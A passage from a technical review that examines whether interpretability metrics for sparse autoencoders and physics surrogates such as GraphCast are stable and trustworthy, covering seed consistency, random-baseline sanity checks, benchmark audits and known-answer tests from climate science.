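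Features without a counterpart could still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatically written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, but the feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

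Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report feature consistency, and achieved a mean similarity of 0.80 on Pythia 160M. They selected each autoencoder's settings to maximise this score, so the 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve. Their measure is also more lenient than the strict count of shared features, because a pair with a similarity of 0.6 still contributes to the mean.

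The two groups also disagree about which autoencoders are more stable. Song and colleagues got their best scores with TopK autoencoders, the type MacMillan and Ouellette used on GraphCast. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older type, which penalises total activation instead of fixing the number of active features. Rarely active features may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues report that the older type had more of them, which lowered its mean score.

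Rare features are generally less consistent across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, the average similarity was 0.51 for features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for the most common ones. This is a concern for weather models because the phenomena people most want to find are often rare.

Autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the language model's activations nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2.2% of its features. Those trained on 50 million tokens shared 28.9%.

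Even these shares may overestimate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same index out of at least 16,384. This would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random values.

The number of features also affects which ones an autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied this number instead of the seed to test whether autoencoders find a unique, complete and indivisible set of features. Larger autoencoders had some features that smaller ones lacked, so the smaller sets were incomplete.

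Other features in the larger autoencoders combined simpler ones. For example, three colours and three shapes need only six features, but an autoencoder with room for nine may learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

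A larger autoencoder for GraphCast might similarly split a cyclone feature by hemisphere, since cyclones rotate in opposite directions north and south of the equator. If the original feature had an F1 of 1 and each new feature covered half of the total storm area and nothing else, each new feature's F1 would be 0.67, even though GraphCast had not changed.

### Unstable features in a stable space

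In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many other runs had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training lowered the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

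Stability turned out to be a useful check on interpretation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. In the trained model, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

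The unstable features had some structure in common across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the leading directions spanned by one run's unstable features also describe those of other runs well. But a run's unstable features occupy roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two random spaces of that size would share about 60% of their squared length. Better evidence comes from a classifier they trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions. It worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with about 0.18 for calling every feature unstable.

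Gerasimov and colleagues propose that each run learns different directions within a shared space. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and autoencoders recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features learned for them reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They caution that this result doesn't prove all instability in real models has the same cause.

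The plane resembles the one that contains the two modes of a travelling wave. If a surrogate represents the phase of vortex shedding as an angle in such a plane, an autoencoder could divide the cycle into several features, with arbitrary boundaries between them. The label "active when a vortex leaves the upper side" might then fit a single feature in one training run but only partly fit each of two features in the next.

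Matching directions is also weak evidence about where features are active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether removing a feature from an image model has nearly the same effect as removing its match, found with another autoencoder seed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two effects is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

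Li also gives a formula for how much the two features' contributions differ at the layer where the removal takes place:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the activation patterns, and $r$ is the second feature's overall strength relative to the first. If two equally strong features have $c=0.95$ but $\rho=0.6$, the difference is 0.86, far above 0.25. For a weather model, $\rho$ would measure how closely the features' maps match across the globe and over time. Two features could point in almost the same direction while one responded mainly to Atlantic storms and the other mainly to Pacific ones.

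### What happens when researchers retrain the model

Researchers have done less work on retraining physics models and comparing their parts. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) describes ten training runs of a cosmology model that uses two numbers to summarise how gas and galaxies alter the distribution of matter. The correlation between runs, allowing for swapped axes and reversed signs, averaged 0.84 and was at least 0.6 for every pair. The paper takes this as evidence that the learned representation is robust.

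But a high average is easy to reach with only two numbers. If they are uncorrelated and vary equally, rotating them by a random angle and then choosing the best match gives an average of

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/4}\cos\theta\,d\theta\approx 0.90 .$$

The result fits a shared two-dimensional summary, but it doesn't show that each number has the same meaning in every run.

Some of a surrogate's behaviour may be more consistent across retrainings than the rest. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports five retrainings of a surrogate on only the two innermost cells of a simulation. The retrained surrogates ran for 70 to 102 steps before failing, but they all failed in the outer region, which was not in their training data.

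A similar experiment on Courant with ten networks would take about three days on one graphics processor, since training one network on the cylinder flow took 7.1 hours. Researchers could keep the same data and anchor points, change only the initial weights, and correlate each anchor's maps across runs on the 30 test simulations. Even untrained networks might produce similar maps because each anchor starts from a fixed point, so researchers should use the correlation between pairs of untrained networks as the chance level.

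### When a group recurs but its members change

Liu and colleagues accept that individual cyclone features change between autoencoders. They argue that researchers should look instead at how the features are organised, because all five autoencoders at layer 8 spread cyclone information over several features in a similar way. They did not try to match individual features between runs. They conclude that no single feature should stand for GraphCast's information about a cyclone.

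This is a reasonable defence of claims about the group. If a similar pattern appears in every autoencoder, the claim that several features in this layer carry information about cyclones doesn't depend on one particular fit. The same reasoning would support the claim that two modes together describe a travelling wave. It doesn't support "feature 613 is GraphCast's cyclone detector" or "this mode is the vortex behind the cylinder", because another equally good fit may contain no such component.

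Claims about groups of features need their own null model, because every autoencoder, even one fitted to an untrained GraphCast, has four features that score best on position. Repeating Liu and colleagues' selection on an untrained network would show how much of the organisation comes from the selection and from the cyclones themselves, whose position and pressure are closely related. Since all five autoencoders were fitted to the same GraphCast, their agreement can't show that another training run of GraphCast would organise cyclones in the same way.

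A feature that no other autoencoder finds can still have a real effect in the network where researchers found it. MacMillan and Ouellette's hurricane experiment remains valid even if other autoencoders miss the direction they changed. An engineer using one trained copy of Courant could likewise rely on a well-tested anchor in it, but would have to test the labels again after retraining.

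## Can the metrics themselves be trusted?

A score can be the same in every training run and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sparse autoencoders fitted to language models. Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an autoencoder has to learn meaningful feature directions to score well. It compares autoencoders with 73,728 features, trained on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, with three versions that stayed partly random. The first kept its feature directions at their random starting values. The second could change its directions, but their cosine similarity with the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. The third kept random weights in its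 encoder, which determines when each feature is active.

The evaluation used four standard scores. Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder explains. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict which passages activate a feature, given another model's description of that feature. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter a model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering its answers about others.

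The best partly random autoencoders scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different versions, and no single version matched the trained autoencoder on every metric.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
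| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two language models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was run only three times, so the other comparisons may have missed real differences.

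The version that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction whose cosine with its starting value is 0.8 can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still turn a feature a long way towards something meaningful. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

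Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. TopK, which MacMillan and Ouellette fitted to GraphCast, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, especially rare ones such as hurricanes.

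### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They fitted autoencoders to trained and random versions of several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the two versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when they replaced every word of the input with fresh noise. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models.

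A likely reason is that many features of a random model respond to a single word, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in random models. This measure therefore distinguished trained models from random ones, which the interpretability score had failed to do.

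Physics models have an advantage because researchers can compare a feature with a storm track or a computed vortex instead of asking whether it is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may differ because any one concept is rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be. Hurricanes are also rare, but a cylinder wake contains vortices in almost every frame, so it may be more like chess. However, even an untrained network's outputs can follow vortices.

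Korznikov and colleagues also raise the problem that some of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of features may match a concept by chance. This problem does apply to GraphCast, and their random-direction test would work there. If an autoencoder with fixed random directions contained a cyclone feature with an F1 close to 0.48, the original autoencoder's match would depend little on the directions it had learned.

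### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. Two of them, SCR and TPP, performed badly. SCR measures how well deleting features removes a bias from a classifier, such as an association between being a doctor and being male. TPP measures whether deleting features damages a classifier for one category without damaging classifiers for other categories.

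With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, which would suggest that training made them worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for synthetic data by giving it the true directions and activations. At SCR's usual setting, this autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

Sparse probing was more reliable, but its scores came close to the maximum too easily. Nearly every autoencoder trained on the synthetic data scored above 0.99 on one version of the test, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In a comparison of four similar designs, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference that stood out clearly from the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

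Chanin also calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. If five repeated measurements have a standard deviation of $s$, the threshold is

$$\Delta = t\,s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s,$$

where $t=2.78$ comes from the usual 95% test with five measurements. The same formula shows how uncertain comparisons between weather models would be. The best cyclone feature in GraphCast had an F1 between 0.345 and 0.512 across five autoencoders, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07. If another model's scores varied as much, the two models' F1 scores would have to differ by about 0.28 for a comparison based on one autoencoder each to be reliable.

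### High scores without physical content

Each family of metrics for physics models has trivial solutions, which score well without tracking anything in the flow.

| Score | Trivial solution | Check that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | A fixed grid of square tiles | Overlap with moving vortices |
| Autocorrelation | A map that brightens slightly in every frame | Predicting the nearest vortex's position |
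| Recall | A region that covers the whole domain | Precision |
| Agreement between training runs | A map fixed by the architecture | Comparison with untrained networks |
| Effect of an intervention | A hard push in almost any direction | Equal pushes in other directions |

Autocorrelation is undefined for a map that never changes, because the formula divides zero by zero. But a map that brightened by the same amount in each of 40 frames would score 0.93. Smoothing can also raise the score of pure noise.

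F1 rewards an overly large component more when the physical structure is itself large. A component that covers the whole domain has an F1 of only 0.10 for a vortex that fills 5% of the channel, but 0.67 for a wake that fills half of it.

Courant's optional Gaussian window shows how a design can produce a good score by itself. Kumar and colleagues add the term

$$b_k(x)=-\frac{|x-p_k|^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

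to the score of anchor $k$ at position $x$, where $p_k$ is the anchor's position and $\sigma_k$ the window's width. They choose the starting widths so that the windows roughly tile the domain. Suppose the anchors formed an 8 by 8 grid, each window started one grid spacing wide, and the learned scores were all equal. At the position of an anchor away from the edges, that anchor and its eight neighbours would have 96% of the weight. Without the window, they would have 14%.

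A locality score for this version therefore mostly measures the window. Training can widen or narrow each window, so the change in width would be more informative. If the windows narrowed around the pump's blades and widened elsewhere, the network would have learned where the flow needs finer detail.

### Testing a metric before using it

A metric should pass several checks before anyone uses it to support a claim. If the claim is about what a network has learned, trained networks should score higher than untrained ones. The score should fall steadily as researchers damage a structure they have planted. It should not change with irrelevant details such as mesh resolution, and should rank methods consistently when minor settings change. Chanin lists similar requirements and adds that repeated measurements should agree.

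For example, we plant a vortex that fills a 4-by-4 block of cells on a grid of 20 columns and 12 rows. The component starts as an identical block in the same place, and we slide it downstream. The fractions skill score compares the share of each neighbourhood that each region covers, using a window five cells wide.

| Columns moved | F1 | Fractions skill score | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
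| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

F1 reaches zero as soon as the blocks separate, while the fractions skill score keeps falling until the component has moved eight columns. The effective number of cells never changes, which is reasonable because it isn't meant to measure position.

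But the effective number also fails as a measure of compactness, because it does not depend on where the cells are. If we scatter the component's 16 cells at random over the grid, the effective number is still 16, although the largest connected piece usually shrinks to two or three cells. To show that an anchor is compact, we also need the size of its largest connected piece or the typical distance of its weight from its centre.

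For the resolution check, we split every cell into four. A displacement of two original columns still gives an F1 of 0.50. The effective number of cells rises to 64, but the effective area stays the same. With a window of five new cells, the fractions skill score drops from 0.77 to 0.63. With a window of ten new cells, which covers the original distance, the score returns to 0.77. Papers should therefore give the window's width in cylinder diameters or kilometres.

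Two valid metrics can rank components differently. A full-sized block three columns out of place has an F1 of 0.25 and a fractions skill score of 0.55. A 2 by 2 cell block at the vortex's centre has an F1 of 0.40 and a fractions skill score of 0.52. The small block ranks higher on F1 and the displaced block ranks higher on the fractions skill score, so researchers need to decide in advance whether size or position matters more to their claim.

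### Known answers in climate science

Geoscientists began building tests with known answers several years ago, mainly for methods that explain how much each input contributed to a prediction. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points. They computed the output as a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

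$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i).$$

The true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. A network was trained that explained over 99% of the variance in the output, and the results of several explanation methods were then compared with the true contributions.

The best methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth, while the gradient method scored close to zero. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, not the input's contribution. If $C_i(x_i)=2x_i$ and $x_i=-1$, the gradient is $+2$ but the contribution is $-2$. A method can therefore measure one quantity correctly and still score badly if the reference is a different quantity.

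The score also depends on how well the model has learned the system. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied one of the best methods to a linear model that explained only 65% of the variance, the average correlation fell to about 0.55. The known answer describes the artificial climate, so it tests an explanation fairly only if the model closely reproduces that climate. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extended this approach to image-processing networks, using pictures of circles and squares, and noted that some mismatch always remains because the network is only an approximation.

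More recently, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) used shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It argues that researchers can't know the true explanation map for a real photograph in advance, because a classifier may rely on the background or another shortcut. Planting a vortex in a surrogate's training data has the same limit, since researchers would know where the vortex was but not how the network used it.

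Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared explanation methods without known answers. Their networks estimated the decade from a global temperature map. They scored each method on five properties, with two metrics per property, and converted the results into skill relative to a random explanation $q_r$. For metrics with a perfect score of 1, the skill is

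$$S=\frac{q-q_r}{1-q_r}.$$

One property was faithfulness, meaning that altering the inputs an explanation marks as important should change the prediction. Of the two faithfulness metrics, one gave every method positive skill. The other gave the gradient-based methods negative skill because it treats each value in an explanation as a contribution to the prediction. Another property was localisation, the share of the most important points that lie in an expected region, here the North Atlantic. Every method scored poorly on it, and Bommer and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong region. The method with the best localisation on one network was second worst on the other, so a ranking from one architecture may not hold for another.

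*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch between questions and references by deriving a separate reference for each family of methods. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection, and computes the references directly from them. The network forecasts the system with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, but its sensitivities and contributions can differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts are best.

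A model can have a small forecast error but a large error in sensitivity. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Interventions on surrogates depend on how the model responds to changes, so errors in sensitivity matter for them. However, this benchmark can't test claims about vortices, because a system with three variables has no spatial regions.

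### When a metric becomes a target

Publishing a metric gives developers a reason to optimise it. For example, a developer could improve Courant's locality score by narrowing the Gaussian windows. Optimising a metric isn't always harmful, and when Dokme and Vishwanath trained autoencoders for temporal coherence, the features also became more informative. But if a model was trained to score well on a metric, a high score mainly shows that the training worked.

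Developers can also choose the metric after seeing the results. Chanin found that metrics ranked very different autoencoders in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 when the autoencoders were similar. Someone who slightly modified an autoencoder could therefore often find a metric that ranked it first.

One safeguard is to require a component to score well on several metrics that fail in different ways. Korznikov and colleagues' results support this, since each of their partly random autoencoders scored clearly worse than the trained one on at least one metric. Averaging the scores would lose this advantage, because high scores can offset a low one. A fixed tile that scored 1 for compactness, 1 for stability and 0.1 for overlap with a vortex would average 0.7, the same as a component that scored 0.7 on all three. Requiring at least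 0.5 on each metric would reject only the tile.

Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't help if they all miss the same fault. A component that copied local vorticity could score well on compactness, overlap and tracking even if the forecast never used it, and only an intervention would reveal this. Developers could also hold one metric and some flows out of development. For Courant, the held-out flows could include cylinders larger than any in the training data.
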